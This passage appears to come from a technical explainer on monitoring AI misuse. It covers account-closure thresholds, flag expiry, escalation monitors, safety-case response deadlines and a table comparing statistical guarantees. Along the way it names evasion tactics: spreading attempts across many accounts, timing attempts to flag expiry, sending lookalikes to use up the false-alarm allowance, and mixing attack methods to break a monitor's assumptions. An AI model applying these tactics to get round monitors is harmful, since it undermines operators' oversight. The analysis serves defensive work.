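Lowering the number of flags that closes an account makes attacks more expensive, but it also closes more honest accounts. The table shows the effect on customers who each send 5,000 harmless exchanges a year, if the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of those exchanges at random.

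| Flags before closure | Accounts the attack needs | Honest customers closed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83,000 | 46% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 11% |
| 10 | 25,000 | 0.03% |

Some users trigger more false alarms than others, however. A biologist whose work triggers the monitor in 1% of exchanges would collect ten flags after about 1,000 exchanges. The operator could let flags expire, but that would also help patient attackers. If flags lasted a month, an account could collect nine every month and stay open. An attacker willing to spread the 500,000 attempts over a year would then need only about 2,300 accounts.

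Reviewers could clear false alarms before they count towards closure. This protects the biologist, but it equally protects someone who sends harmless lookalikes to use up the false-alarm allowance.

Closing accounts is a simple case of the monitoring across traffic that UK AISI recommends. In another example, from Qian and colleagues, the system sends every later prompt in the stream to stricter review once an alarm for unfamiliar attack methods goes off. The bound on false alarms applies when the last 12 prompts are independent draws from one known method, a condition attackers can break by mixing methods. The bound also applies to each moment separately, so the risk of a mistaken and permanent escalation can grow over a long stream.

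All these limits make it harder to discover a jailbreak, but they don't make a known one harder to use. Someone who copies a working prompt may need only one attempt, and an attacker who develops a prompt on another company's model doesn't risk any accounts with this operator.

### A deadline for responding

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month of finding that its risk is heading past the limit. If better safeguards aren't ready by then, the developer restricts access to the model. The month is a placeholder for whatever response time a real developer could reliably meet.

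The argument depends on how long misuse takes. Red-teamers first measure how long people need to get past the safeguards for a representative set of harmful requests. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day, so the work would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days for the same chance of success. Experts then estimate how many people would keep going that long.

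Clymer and colleagues test account closures separately, because constant bans would slow the red team down. Red-team members keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the operator would have banned them. Another team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. The 25,000 accounts in the earlier example add about 12 years of full-time work if replacing each one takes an hour, but only 417 hours if software can do it in a minute.

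The developer chooses the deadline by simulating what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. In the example simulation, risk passed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response is fast enough if the developer discovers the jailbreak within two months.

Random audits may not find a rarely used jailbreak quickly. If attackers use one once a day, a 1% random audit has only a 45% chance of finding it within 60 days. The safety case relies instead on continuous red-teaming, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and buying jailbreaks on black markets.

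The simulation also assumes that the new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse. If it did, risk would reach the limit sooner. Clymer and colleagues caution that the numbers in such a model are highly uncertain. They add that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that happen quickly.

An operator who can cut off access can also give a formal guarantee. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that continued monitoring with permanent revocation can limit the number of violations in excess of a reference rate to roughly the square root of the number of trials.

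### Comparison with adaptive regret

| Guarantee | What it limits | Main assumptions | Reactive attackers | Worked number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regret | Extra loss on any stretch, compared with the best candidate | Labels for every round, and at least one good candidate | The bound holds but loses much of its meaning | 74 extra misses in any 1,000 labelled attacks |
| Steady false-alarm rate | False alarms over the whole run | Reviewers judge flags correctly | Covered, but they can make the monitor more lenient | At most 1,011 false alarms per million harmless exchanges |
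| Asking for help | Total added probability of catastrophe | A safe reviewer, and similar exchanges that carry similar risks | Covered | At least 100,000 reviews per million exchanges |
| Limit on probing | Attempts per account | Costly accounts, and a monitor that flags many attempts | Covered unless they reduce the share flagged | 25,000 accounts for 500,000 attempts |
| Deadline for responding | How long a known jailbreak keeps working | Early discovery and slow-moving harm | Covered if red-teamers are at least as capable | One month to respond, with three months before risk passes the limit |

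The adaptive regret figure comes from Fixed Share with 20 candidates, tuned to stretches of 1,000 attacks. The asking-for-help figure leaves out constants and logarithms, so the real requirement could be much higher.

An operator can combine these promises. The false-alarm rule still works if the operator retrains the monitor in response to a new jailbreak, because the rule's proof allows the scores to change at any time. Human review, however, becomes less reliable after a policy change, because the theorem assumes that reviewers keep following the same rule.
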